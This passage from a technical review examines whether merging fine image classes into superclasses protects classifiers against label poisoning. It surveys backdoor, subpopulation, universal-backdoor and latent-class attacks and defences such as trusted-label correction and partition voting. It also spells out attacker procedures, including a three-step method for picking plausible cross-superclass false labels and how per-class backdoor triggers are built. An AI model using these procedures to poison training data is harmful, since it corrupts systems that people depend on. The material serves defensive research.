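|---|---|---|
| One network | 10 superclasses | 96.52% |
| One network | 253 fine classes | 71.18% |
| Specialists, told the right superclass | 253 fine classes | 75.07% |
| Superclass network, then the specialist it selects | 253 fine classes | about 73.5% |

(The paper reports the last result as "3.30% better" than the single network. The 73.5% figure assumes this gain is relative, like the paper's other gains.) A larger network, ResNet-152, gained more from the two-stage design, rising from 78.43% to 84.63%.

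Wen and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that most fine-class errors stay inside a superclass. The figures imply that about 88% do, although they come from two separate networks. If wrong answers were random, about 27% would stay inside a superclass, mostly because 116 of the 253 classes are dogs.

The system can't correct a mistake made in the first stage. The superclass network classified 17.71% of truck images as cars, and the car specialist can only output a type of car. An owner who expects many such mistakes could merge cars and trucks into one superclass, but the specialist's task would then be harder.

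All the networks in this study started from parameters trained on ImageNet, which includes the same classes with their fine labels. This did no harm because those labels hadn't been poisoned. But if an owner starts the first model from a network trained on poisoned fine labels, the false labels influence it before any classes are merged. Starting the specialists from the finished superclass network is safer. The paper does this in a memory-saving version, where each specialist is a set of small changes to the superclass network and takes up about 20% of a full network's storage. The fine labels then never alter the superclass network itself.

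### Using both levels at once

Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, also train separate coarse and fine networks, but their fine network chooses among all the classes. If q(c) is its probability for class c and r(s) is the coarse network's probability for superclass s, the combined probability is

q(c) · r(g(c)) / Σ q(j) · r(g(j)), summed over all fine classes j

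The combination raised accuracy on clean data from 63.56% to 64.67% on iNaturalist-19, which has photographs of 1,010 species in 72 broader groups. Jain and colleagues prove that the combination never lowers the probability of the right fine class if the coarse network ranks the right superclass first.

Unfortunately, the same proof covers every class in that superclass, including the one the attacker chose. The formula multiplies the probabilities of "leopard" and "lion" by the same number, so if a poisoned fine network gives "lion" three times the probability of "leopard", the combined prediction does too. The coarse network can help only with confusion between superclasses.

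The weighted loss of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, combines a superclass loss and a fine-class loss in a single network, with equal weight in the main tests. The false labels were random rather than chosen by an attacker. Uniform errors were equally likely to move an image to any other class, while class-dependent errors tended to move it to a class that a trained network confuses with the true one. On CIFAR-100, the share of false labels ranged from 20% to 55%. The table gives some of the fine-class results at the end of training.

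| Dataset | False labels | Fine loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, uniform | 63.25% | 64.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50%, uniform | 39.43% | 41.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25%, class-dependent | 62.15% | 62.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55%, class-dependent | 40.03% | 40.85% |
| ANIMAL-10N | About 8%, real mistakes | 85.94% | 86.38% |

ANIMAL-10N contains five pairs of similar animals, such as cat and lynx, and each pair formed a superclass. This should suit the method well, yet the gain was equivalent to 22 of the 5,000 test images. The network still has to learn the difference between a cat and a lynx from the fine labels, including the false ones.

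Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to coarse labels being cleaner. This doesn't fit the CIFAR-100 results very well, because the method helped more with uniform errors, and merging corrects few of these. When half the fine labels are wrong in this way, 48% of the superclass labels are wrong too.

Another possible explanation is that the superclass loss makes the network memorise individual false labels more slowly. In a test on 94 kinds of app icon with half the labels wrong, the method raised accuracy from 60.41% to 66.01% early in training, but only from 55.58% to 55.77% at the end. If this explanation is right, an owner who uses this loss should also stop training early.

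### Learning from several groupings

As mentioned earlier, the method of Fotakis and colleagues can recover fine classes from coarse labels if the grouping varies from image to image. They describe such data in three steps:

1. Draw an image x, which has a true fine class z.
2. Choose one of several groupings at random.
3. Label the image with the group that contains z.

The groupings must together preserve enough information about the fine classes. To make this precise, take any two distributions of fine classes, D₁ and D₂, and let D₁′ and D₂′ be the distributions of group labels they produce. The condition is that, for some γ above zero,

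TV( D₁′, D₂′ ) ≥ γ · TV( D₁, D₂ )

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A single grouping that merges leopards and lions gives γ = 0, because both always get the same label, and more photographs would not help.

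Two groupings can be enough to recover the fine labels, even if neither separates all the classes. Suppose each photograph comes with the answer to one of two questions, chosen at random.

| Animal | Is it a cat? | What is its coat like? |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | Yes | Spotted |
| Lion | Yes | Plain |
| Bear | No | Plain |
| Skunk | No | Striped |

If half the answers to the first question are "yes", and the answers to the second are 30% spotted, 50% plain and 20% striped, then leopards are 30% of the animals and skunks are 20%. Lions are the remaining cats (50 − 30 = 20%), and bears are the remaining non-cats (50 − 20 = 30%).

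Not every pair of groupings works. If the second question instead put leopards with bears and lions with skunks, a collection of half leopards and half skunks would produce the same answers as one of half lions and half bears. Both questions would split 50–50 in either case. (If every photograph had both answers, the problem would disappear, because each animal would have its own combination.)

These overall shares are not enough to train a classifier, which also requires averages over finely labelled data, such as the average direction in which to adjust a parameter. To estimate the average of a quantity q(x, z), the algorithm takes each fine class i in turn and keeps each image x with probability q(x, i). It uses the kept images' group labels to estimate the share of them in class i, as in the example, and multiplies this share by the average of q(x, i) over all images. The sum of these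 products over all the fine classes is the estimate.

The guarantee requires on the order of k⁴ / (τ³γ²) images, ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of fine classes and τ is the permitted error. With 100 classes, k⁴ alone is 100 million. A practical method might need far fewer images, but the theorem is better evidence that such learning is possible than that it can be done with a realistic number of images.

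A false label breaks the third step, which assumes that the group always contains the true class. Suppose an attacker labels a tenth of the leopards "lion", and the owner works out the answers to both questions from the fine labels. The answer to "Is it a cat?" is still right for these leopards, but the answer about their coats changes from spotted to plain. The owner now counts 27% spotted and 53% plain, and calculates 27% leopards and 23% lions, which are the same shares as in the poisoned labels.

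The same thing happens with any set of groupings made from those labels. A grouping that merges leopards and lions doesn't help tell them apart, and one that separates them passes on the false label. Using several groupings helps only if their labels come from different sources, for instance if an annotator outside the attacker's control looks at the photographs and describes the coats.

Learning is sometimes possible despite false labels. In *Learning from Indirect Observations*, Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2019) treat false labels and coarse labels as cases of the same problem. They prove that if learning from true labels would eventually find the right answer, learning from these labels will too, provided that different distributions of true classes produce different distributions of observed labels. But their method also needs to know how often each class receives each label,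 and assumes that this does not depend on the image. An attacker keeps those rates secret, and can break the assumption by choosing to mislabel the leopards that look most like lions.

### A small set of checked labels

An owner can estimate the rates by checking some labels by hand. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, tested this on CIFAR-100 with false labels chosen at random within each superclass, which are the kind that merging would correct. Their method keeps all 100 classes:

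1. Train a network on the untrusted labels.
2. Run it on the trusted images of each class i and average its outputs. The averages estimate Tᵢⱼ, the probability that an image of class i carries the label j.
3. Train a new network on all the images. For untrusted images, use the estimated T to convert its predicted classes into predicted labels before calculating the loss. For trusted images, use the ordinary loss.

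If an estimated tenth of leopards are labelled "lion", the new network's loss for predicting "leopard" on an image labelled "lion" is smaller than it would be without the correction. The table gives error rates averaged over the whole range of corruption, from no false labels to the maximum.

| Trusted share of the data | Trusted images only | All images, no correction | All images, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
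| 5% | 82.4% | 50.9% | 34.8% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 51.9% | 30.2% |
| 25% | 52.2% | 54.3% | 25.4% |

The trusted 5% is 2,500 images, or about 25 per class. That was far too few to train a network from scratch, but enough to make the untrusted labels much more useful. The correction would probably work less well against an attacker who picks particular images, because it uses one average rate for each class.

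The alternative is to discard the unchecked fine labels and use only their superclasses. Jain and colleagues tested a similar setup on iNaturalist-19, with coarse labels for every image but fine labels for only ten images of each species. All the labels were correct, and the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training and prediction | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|
| Ten fine labels per species | 24.79% |
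| The same, multiplied by the coarse network's predictions | 33.33% |
| Ten fine labels per species, plus a coarse loss on every image | 51.36% |
| Best combination of methods | 55.13% |
| Fine labels for every image | 63.56% |

Ten fine labels per species is 10,100 of 187,385 labels, or 5.4% (the paper reports 0.5%). With so few fine labels, the best method came within about 8 points of a network trained on all of them. Most of the improvement came from using the coarse labels during training, so an owner should train the second stage on the coarse labels as well as the checked images.

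On CIFAR-100, ten checked images per class would be 1,000 in total, or 50 for an owner worried only about the five large carnivore classes. A specialist choosing between five classes has an easier task than a network choosing between 1,010, but the coarse labels help it less because all its images have the same coarse label.

Two other papers also found that coarse labels can replace many fine ones. One of them, *HIERMATCH* (Garg, Bagga and colleagues, 2021), halved the number of fine labels used on CIFAR-100 by MixMatch, a method that learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and lost only 0.59 points of accuracy. Its design would be risky with unchecked fine labels, however, because the coarse classifier also uses features learned from those labels. A false label inside a superclass could then affect the superclass prediction.

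Su and Maji (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Taxonomic Labels*, report that adding each image's phylum, a very broad biological category, improved accuracy on 810 species by 6%. But most of the methods they tested performed poorly when the extra images included other species. An owner who collects images from the web could have this problem even without an attack.

Appearance may also be enough to separate the fine classes. Grcić and colleagues look for fine classes in images that have only coarse labels, with the number of fine classes known in advance or estimated. The theory above does not rule this out, because leopards and lions look different even when their labels are identical. False fine labels can't mislead such a method, but somebody still has to name each group by looking at a few of its images, and the groups may not match the classes the owner wants.

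It is better to draw the images to check at random from the whole superclass and have someone relabel them without seeing the old labels. If the owner instead takes ten images labelled "lion" and throws out any that turn out to be leopards, the checked set will contain none of the leopards the attacker mislabelled as lions. Those may be the leopards that look most like lions, which are the examples the specialist most needs.

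## How can an attacker adapt to merged classes?

An attacker who knows the grouping can choose false labels that merging doesn't correct. The owner should assume that the attacker knows it. Anyone can download CIFAR-100's superclasses or ImageNet's hierarchy, and a deployed model that outputs "large carnivores" reveals part of its grouping.

### Choosing a target in another superclass

The simplest adaptation is to label leopards "rabbit" instead of "lion". The attacker gives up on having leopards classified as lions, but the most harmful mistakes often cross a superclass boundary anyway.

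An early experiment shows that backdoor attacks can work even when classes are broad. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a network that found traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorted them into three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a mark the size of a Post-it note to stop signs in the training images and relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs. The mark was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The trained network still classified ordinary signs accurately, but it classified stop signs with the mark as speed-limit signs. SecurityWeek reported a success rate of 95%.

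That figure is mainly of historical interest, since the network dates from 2017 and the attack needed a sticker on the real sign. Gu and colleagues did not test merging as a defence, but their three classes illustrate what it would do. With a single speed-limit class, labelling a 30 mph sign "50 mph" would no longer be an error, but labelling a stop sign "speed limit" still would be.

The owner can't respond by merging stop signs with speed-limit signs, because a car has to tell them apart, but can check the labels instead. Wrong labels that cross superclasses are often easier to spot, as in Dey and Islam's comparison of trucks and deer, but finding them takes a lot of work. The leopards labelled "rabbit" are no longer among the 2,500 CIFAR-100 training images labelled as large carnivores, so the owner has to search the other 47,500. One quick look at each may not be enough, because the paid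 annotators in Wei and colleagues' experiment got about a quarter of the superclasses wrong.

### Aiming at the border between superclasses

An attacker who expects such a check can look for two similar fine classes in different superclasses. Wolves and foxes are such a pair in CIFAR-100's official list, so a wolf labelled "fox" still has the wrong label after merging, and the error looks accidental.

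There is good evidence that networks are weak at these borders, but it comes from attacks at test time. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) altered images shown to networks trained on the fine classes with correct labels. They changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 and counted an attack as successful only if the network put the image in the wrong superclass. The table gives the share of images that the networks still put in the right superclass. "Hardened" networks were trained on attacked images.

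| Attack | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, hardened | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary untargeted attack | 26.5% | 43.1% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Aimed at the likeliest outside class | 0% | 28.2% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Tries every outside class | 0% | 25.4% | 0% | 20.6% |

(For ImageNet, Kumano and colleagues used 558 superclasses with an average of only 1.79 classes each, so an image could leave its superclass very easily.)

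On CIFAR-100, the attacker can target only the class that the network scores highest for the unaltered image, excluding classes in the image's own superclass. This worked almost as well as trying all 95 classes outside the superclass, and against the hardened network it took about one minute instead of 138. Ozbulak and colleagues found a similar pattern in 115,695 successful attacks on ImageNet, where 59.8% of the images ended up in one of the three classes that the network ranked highest for the original. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes another test-time attack that groups the labels and avoids the image's own group.

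Kumano and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks can't cause superclass errors, but in their own results the ordinary attack lowered superclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 61 points. Aiming outside the superclass causes more of these errors, though ordinary attacks already cause many.

An attacker could apply the same idea to training labels in three steps:

1. Train a network on similar public images.
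2. For each image of the source class, find the highest-scoring fine class outside its superclass.
3. Pick the images for which that score is closest to the score of the true class, and give them the other class's label.

This procedure is inferred from the test-time results, which include no poisoned labels. The false labels would survive merging and look plausible. They might also do less damage per image than cruder ones, because they mostly affect wolves that already look like foxes, and the model could still classify typical wolves correctly.

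The owner's best response is to change which classes are grouped together. Moving wolves into the same superclass as foxes reduces label resolution by almost nothing. Merging the two superclasses completely removes one bit from the label of each of their images, or 0.1 bits per label averaged across CIFAR-100. Either change creates a new boundary the attacker can examine, but grouping classes by appearance should leave fewer similar-looking classes in different superclasses.

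A defender can also respond by training on attacked images, but this lowers accuracy much more. In Kumano and colleagues' tests, networks trained this way were 11 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 17.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. This training also addresses altered images, so there is no particular reason to expect it to help against mislabelled ones, such as wolves labelled "fox".

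### Attacking one subgroup inside a superclass

After merging, leopards are a subgroup of a larger class. The attacker doesn't need to damage the whole class, only the model's answers for leopards. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks of this kind. They measure success by the target damage, which is the rise in the error rate on the subgroup G:

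Pr[ f′(x) ≠ y | x in G ] − Pr[ f(x) ≠ y | x in G ]

Here f is the clean model and f′ is the poisoned one. The collateral damage is the same difference for images outside G, and the attacker wants to keep it small.

The attacker can add images to the training set but can't see or change the images already in it. They have a separate collection of similar images and, in the main tests, know the architecture of the victim's network. The attack works as follows:

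1. Train a network on the separate collection and record its internal features for each image.
2. Divide the images into 100 clusters with K-means and choose one as the subgroup.
3. Add images from that cluster to the victim's training set, all with the same false label. Their number is α times the number of training images already in the cluster.

An attacker with suitable annotations, such as the colour of each car, can use them to define the subgroup instead. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later paper on the same attack, also describes finding subgroups by clustering a model's internal features.

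The next table gives the average target damage in the five worst-hit clusters of CIFAR-10. The small network started from random parameters, and the large one from parameters learned on ImageNet.

| α | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.3 points | 29.4 points |
| 1 | 32.7 points | 61.6 points |
| 2 | 48.0 points | 62.7 points |

When α was 1, the average collateral damage was only 1.4 points for the small network and 1.3 for the large one. In the worst case, 126 added images, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate in one cluster by 74 points.

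These are the five most damaged clusters out of 100, so an attacker targeting a particular subgroup should expect less damage. The attack also depends on knowing the victim's network. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the clusters with a different architecture, the average damage to the worst five at α = 1 fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points.

None of these tests merged any classes, but one used labels that were already broad. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the networks classified people only as male or female, while the attacker chose subgroups by race and age. Accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was the same at all three values of α, which suggests that this subgroup had very few test images. The clustering attack gives better evidence, as it caused 38.5 points of damage in the large network's five worst-hit clusters with an average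 of 38 added images. A two-class label set does not stop an attacker from damaging a narrow group.

Clean-label attacks also work better when the target images are grouped. Jagielski and colleagues ran the existing Witches' Brew attack against sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images, altering up to 500 training images. It succeeded on 7.2% of the targets when they were drawn at random from one class and on 13.4% when they came from one cluster. At test time, a single pattern can lower accuracy on several classes. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) designed a pattern that lowered accuracy by 48.8 points on five CIFAR-100 classes and by 17.3 points on the other 95. They chose the five by their position in the class list, so an attacker could presumably choose the members of one superclass just as easily.

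Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic defences. Suppose a dataset of n images consists of k separate subgroups, and the learner chooses a label for each subgroup using only that subgroup's images. Then some attack that adds at most n/k images will change the learned model more than half the time. If a subgroup has as many false labels as true ones, the learner can't distinguish between them. Merging changes the labels but not the number of subgroups in the images, so it does not remove this weakness. The theorem covers only two-class problems, and neural networks may not label each subgroup independently. Even at α = 2, accuracy did not fall to zero on any subgroup in the experiments.

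Existing filters gave mixed results. TRIM, which repeatedly discards the training examples with the highest loss, reduced the damage to one UTKFace subgroup from 48 points to zero but raised it from 24 to 26 in another. TRIM can fail when false labels outnumber true ones in the subgroup. The model then learns the false label, so the correctly labelled images have the higher loss and TRIM discards them. Another filter, activation clustering, found every poisoned image in one test but discarded 25.7% of the training set along with them, and the damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

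Jagielski and colleagues suggest a carefully annotated validation set as a possible way around the theorem. An owner who scores each fine class separately on a hand-checked test set already has most of such a set. But scoring by fine class can miss an attack on a subgroup that has no label of its own, such as leopards photographed at night.

### Images of a class the owner never listed

The latent-class attack, which researchers proposed in June 2026, uses images of a class that isn't in the label set. The attacker labels them as a known class, and the model learns to treat the unknown class as part of the known one. For example, a face recognition system might learn to accept a stranger as an employee.

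To test the attack on CIFAR-10, the researchers removed one class from the label set and gave all its training images the label of another. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of classes. The models put 93.4% of test images from the removed class into the attacker's chosen class, and their accuracy on the nine remaining classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the attack's success rate was 77.2%, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.6%.

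The attack relabelled 5,000 images, which were a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set and half of all images with the chosen label, so the results are weak evidence of what a few dozen images could do. Some of the success may also not be due to the attack, because a clean model that has never seen a truck still has to choose one of the nine listed classes, and "automobile" is a likely choice.

If an attacker uses images of an object that has no class of its own, merging helps when the broader label is true of that object. CIFAR-100 has no class for jaguars, but a jaguar labelled "lion" is correctly labelled once "lion" is merged into "large carnivores". A jaguar labelled "rabbit" is still mislabelled after "rabbit" is merged into "small mammals". Similarly, in a face recognition system that identifies employees, no useful grouping of employees would correct the label on a stranger's photo.

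The researchers also propose a way to detect the attack without access to the training data. The method searches for an artificial image that the model confidently assigns to a known class, even though the model's internal features for that image don't resemble those of any known class. No such image should exist for a clean model. The search needs 30 correctly labelled images per class and starts from 64 different points.

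| Detector | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| MMBD | 0.58 | 0.60 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the two older backdoor detectors were of little use here. The new method is promising, but each test included only ten clean models, which is too few for a precise estimate of false alarms. It may also work less well on merged classes because it compares images with the average features of each class, and the average of a bear, a leopard and a wolf doesn't describe any of them well. An owner could avoid this by calculating a separate average for each fine class, but for CIFAR-100 that would require 3,000 checked images instead of 600.

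### Influencing the grouping itself

If the owner computes the grouping from the training data, the attacker can try to influence which classes are merged. Attacks on automatic grouping date back to at least 2014, when Biggio and others published a paper on poisoning malware clustering, which Jagielski and colleagues cite. The following example is invented.

An owner wants to merge four classes into two pairs, and chooses the pairing for which a trained network makes the most confusions within pairs. The attacker plans to label leopards "tiger", so they need the owner to put leopards and tigers in different pairs. They therefore add leopards labelled "lion", which cause 13 extra confusions between leopards and lions.

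| Grouping | Confusions captured before | Confusions captured after |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard with tiger, lion with bear | 20 + 12 = 32 | 20 + 12 = 32 |
| Leopard with lion, tiger with bear | 16 + 4 = 20 | 29 + 4 = 33 |
| Leopard with bear, lion with tiger | 5 + 18 = 23 | 5 + 18 = 23 |

The owner now merges leopards with lions. This corrects the attacker's decoy labels, but every leopard labelled "tiger" is still mislabelled.

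The attacker's "tiger" labels also increase the confusion between leopards and tigers, which gives the owner a reason to merge those two classes. The attacker then needs even more decoys. Grouping classes by confusion therefore offers some resistance to a simple attack on one pair.

An attacker can also exploit the defence itself. Someone who mislabels enough stop signs as speed-limit signs, or the reverse, may cause the owner's procedure to merge the two classes. The false labels then become correct, but the model can no longer distinguish the two signs, so it cannot be used to alert a driver to stop.

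Measuring confusion on trusted data, as recommended earlier, prevents this, but the owner has to collect that data. Using a published grouping takes less work, and the attacker can't influence it through the training data, but they can look it up. Either way, someone should read through the final groups before training. This takes a few minutes for 20 superclasses, and a group containing both stop signs and speed-limit signs would be hard to miss.

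### Backdoors aimed at every class

The usual backdoor sends images to a single target class. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built one that lets the attacker choose any class at test time, with a different trigger for each. The triggers are not independent, because similar classes get similar ones:

1. Run 25 images of each class through a public network and reduce their internal features to 30 numbers.
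2. Give each class a code of 30 bits. A bit is 1 if the class's average for that number is above the average over all classes, and 0 otherwise.
3. Draw the code as a grid of black and white squares in the corner of some randomly chosen training images, and relabel those images as the class it stands for.

Leopards and lions have similar features, so their codes share many bits, and learning one trigger helps the network learn the other. The table compares the average attack success rate over all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the rate for triggers chosen at random.

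| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Related triggers | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

At the lowest rate, each class had only two poisoned images. To measure how much classes help each other, Schneider and colleagues put a single poisoned image in each of 100 classes and varied the number in the other 900. As that number grew, the success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%. They conclude that protecting one class requires protecting the whole dataset. If an owner merges only the large carnivores in CIFAR-100 and leaves the other 95 classes alone, poisoned images of furniture could therefore strengthen a backdoor that makes the model predict "large carnivores".

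Schneider and colleagues did not test merged labels, but merging would probably make their attack easier. Suppose an owner merges the 1,000 classes into 200 groups of five. The attacker picked the images to poison at random, so almost none of them belong to the same group as their false label, and merging corrects only about 0.4% of the false labels. Each group now has ten poisoned images, whereas each class had two. If the classes in a group are similar, their triggers are similar too, and the network no longer has to tell those triggers apart. The attacker can no longer target a fine class, because the merged model doesn't predict fine classes for any user.

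Another of their experiments weakly supports the same conclusion. With 12,000 poisoned images, the success rate was 99.73% for 2,000 classes, 91.75% for 4,000 and 47.31% for 6,000. The datasets with more classes also contained more images, so the poisoned share fell from about 0.40% to 0.15%, which alone could explain the decline.

Removing the backdoor after training takes many clean images. Fine-tuning on 12,800 of them, or 1% of the training set, lowered the attack's success rate only from 80.1% to 70.3%. Removing the backdoor completely took about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images, and an owner with that many trusted images could train on those alone.

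The grid is plainly visible, so an owner who looks through the images could find it, but newer versions are harder to see. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that models the relations between classes to design a nearly invisible trigger for each class. It reports success rates of up to 91.3% on ImageNet at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%.

### When the attacker has to guess

Keeping the grouping secret takes the owner no effort, but it rarely protects much. An attacker who picks a target class at random from CIFAR-100 has a 96% chance of picking one outside the source's superclass. If the owner has merged CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, the chance is only about 53%. Even then, an attacker who wants dogs misclassified can raise the odds by choosing trucks instead of cats as the target, since almost any sensible grouping would separate dogs from trucks.

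Some attacks don't require the attacker to guess which classes the owner will merge. The cluster-wise perturbations described earlier don't depend on the owner's labels, and the attacker can build a universal backdoor without that information.

Keeping the grouping secret helps most against attacks that swap labels between similar classes in different groups. Labelling wolves "fox" works against Krizhevsky's superclasses, which separate the two animals, but fails if the owner has grouped animals by appearance. An attacker who doesn't know the grouping has to choose between a similar label, which merging may correct, and a less similar one, which a reviewer is more likely to notice. Secrecy helps only until the model is in use, when the attacker can show it a wolf and a fox, compare the outputs, and prepare better labels for the next round of training.

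## Do the remaining attacks need more poisoned images?

Merging does not remove false labels from another superclass, such as "rabbit" for leopards. The attacker may need more of these labels, though, because the class under attack is now five times larger. In the earlier CIFAR-100 example, the 50 mislabelled leopards are only 2% of the large carnivores but still 10% of the leopards. Which share matters depends on the type of model.

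### Flexible models follow nearby images

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* that image networks behave much like the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a test image the most common label among the most similar training images. With false labels on a random 20% of the MNIST digits, a network still classified almost every test digit correctly. When the same number of false labels fell on groups of similar digits, accuracy dropped to about 80%.

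This is because concentrated errors outnumber the correct labels in some neighbourhoods, which random errors rarely do. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator labelling every poodle "cat". Poodles are a small part of the class "dog", but most of the images near a poodle are other poodles, also labelled "cat". The experiments imitated careless annotators, not attackers, though an attack on leopards is concentrated in the same way.

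Suppose that 80% of the training images near a test leopard are leopards, and the attacker relabels some of the 500 training leopards "rabbit" at random. The table shows how merging affects the number of false labels needed to outvote the correct answer under this rule.

| The other 20% of nearby images | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Lions | 251 | 313 |
| Chairs | 251 | 251 |
| Squirrels | 251 | 188 |

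After merging, lion images help the defence because their labels now support the correct answer. Squirrels are small mammals, so their labels support the attacker's answer. Merging raises or lowers the number of poisoned images needed by about a quarter, far less than a factor of five.

Real networks can fail with much less poison than this, as they did with the truck recordings. The subpopulation attacks described earlier also worked with broad labels.

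### Linear models depend more on the whole class

A linear model separates classes with flat boundaries, so it can't easily make an exception for one small region. The simplest example is a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. If 50 of the 550 images labelled "rabbit" are leopards, they move that class's average 9.1% of the way towards the leopards' average. After merging, they are 50 of the 2,550 images labelled "small mammal" and move the average only 2.0% of the way.

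Dilution does work in this case. An owner who freezes a pretrained network and trains only its last layer is fitting a linear model, so they may get some of the same benefit.

Images close to a boundary are still at risk. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* studies how few training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and misclassifies one test point. In one case, changing two labels was enough for a handwritten "0" to be classified as a "4". When a point lies at the edge of its class, the boundary only has to move past it and a few neighbours, however many examples lie deeper in the class.

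Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The paper therefore calculates bounds. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the wrong label, trains a classifier, and counts how many of the original labels the classifier contradicts. The next table gives the averages for three of the paper's 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier retrained on the changed labels predicted the label the attacker wanted.

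| Task | Training examples | Label changes, upper bound | Attack worked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 10.8 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Letter D or O | 1,335 | 38.2 (2.9%) | 55% |
| Pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 1,390 (12.9%) | 98% |

The clothing figure is probably high because pullovers look like shirts, and the count includes images that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. The average lower bound for the same task was only 0.01 changes, so the true minimum could be much smaller. The digit result has the opposite problem, because a classifier that gives the wrong answer may exist even if normal training never finds it. All the tasks had two classes, and none involved merging.

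### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison any training method could withstand. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible method can reliably classify a particular test image. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no method can tolerate more than about

N / n

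poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. If 1,000 clean images are enough to recognise a certain leopard, a training set of 50,000 could tolerate poisoned images only in the order of 50. The reasoning is that when one example in n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will contain about one poisoned example on average. The attacker in this theory is powerful: they know how the clean data is distributed, and can both add and remove examples.

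Wang and colleagues prove the relationship for three simplified problems, but not for photographs or for classification in general. If it holds generally and merging lowers n to n′, the limit rises by a factor of n/n′. Two of the proved cases show how much this factor can vary.

In the first case, a perfect feature extractor has sorted the images into one cluster per class, and the learner only has to match clusters to labels. With k classes, n is at least of order k. The attack in the proof swaps the labels of two classes, which affects 2N/k images. For CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, that is 1,000 images with 100 classes and 5,000 with 20 superclasses. Merging therefore gives the full factor of five, provided the features put all the large carnivores in one cluster.

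In the second case, there are m different inputs with nothing in common, and the learner has to memorise the label of each. The attacker removes every copy of one input, which takes N/m changes. If leopards, lions and the other 98 animals and objects each count as one input, m is 100 whatever the number of labels, and the attacker still has to remove 500 leopards. The value of n hardly changes either. By the formula in the proof, 90% accuracy takes about 228 examples with 100 labels and 224 with 20, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer labels.

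Real images fall between these cases, because leopards share some features with lions and fewer with bears. In the third proved case, each class is a round cloud of points, and n is at least of order k/Δ. Δ is larger when the image is much closer to the centre of its own class than to the centre of any other. Merging reduces k, but a superclass of bears and leopards is unlikely to form one round cloud, so the result doesn't apply directly.

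Merging could even raise n. A network trained on merged labels might need more images to reach the same accuracy on data like Valmadre's, where networks learned the broad groups better from species labels.

### Letting separate models vote

The conjecture gives a ceiling, not a guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence that does give a guarantee, for each test image separately:

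1. Divide the training set into k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train one model on each part, with a procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
3. Let the k models vote, and output the class with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning class has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the answer cannot change as long as the number of additions and removals is at most

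(V₁ − V₂) / 2, rounded down

The formula divides by two because one changed model can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up. The bound can be one lower if ties go to the runner-up. Relabelling or altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

An owner can merge classes by counting votes for superclasses instead of the original classes. The guarantee still holds because each training example affects only one vote. The table shows two hypothetical examples of leopard images, each with 100 votes.

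| Votes | Result before merging | Bound | Result after merging | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard 40, lion 30, rabbit 30 | Leopard | 5 | Large carnivores, 70 to 30 | 20 |
| Leopard 40, rabbit 30, squirrel 30 | Leopard | 5 | Small mammals, 60 to 40 | 10 |

For the first image, merging raises the bound from 5 changes to 20, or from two relabelled images to ten. For the second, merging turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and the bound now applies to the wrong answer. The owner could avoid this error by finding the winning fine class and then looking up its superclass, but the first image's bound would then stay at 5.

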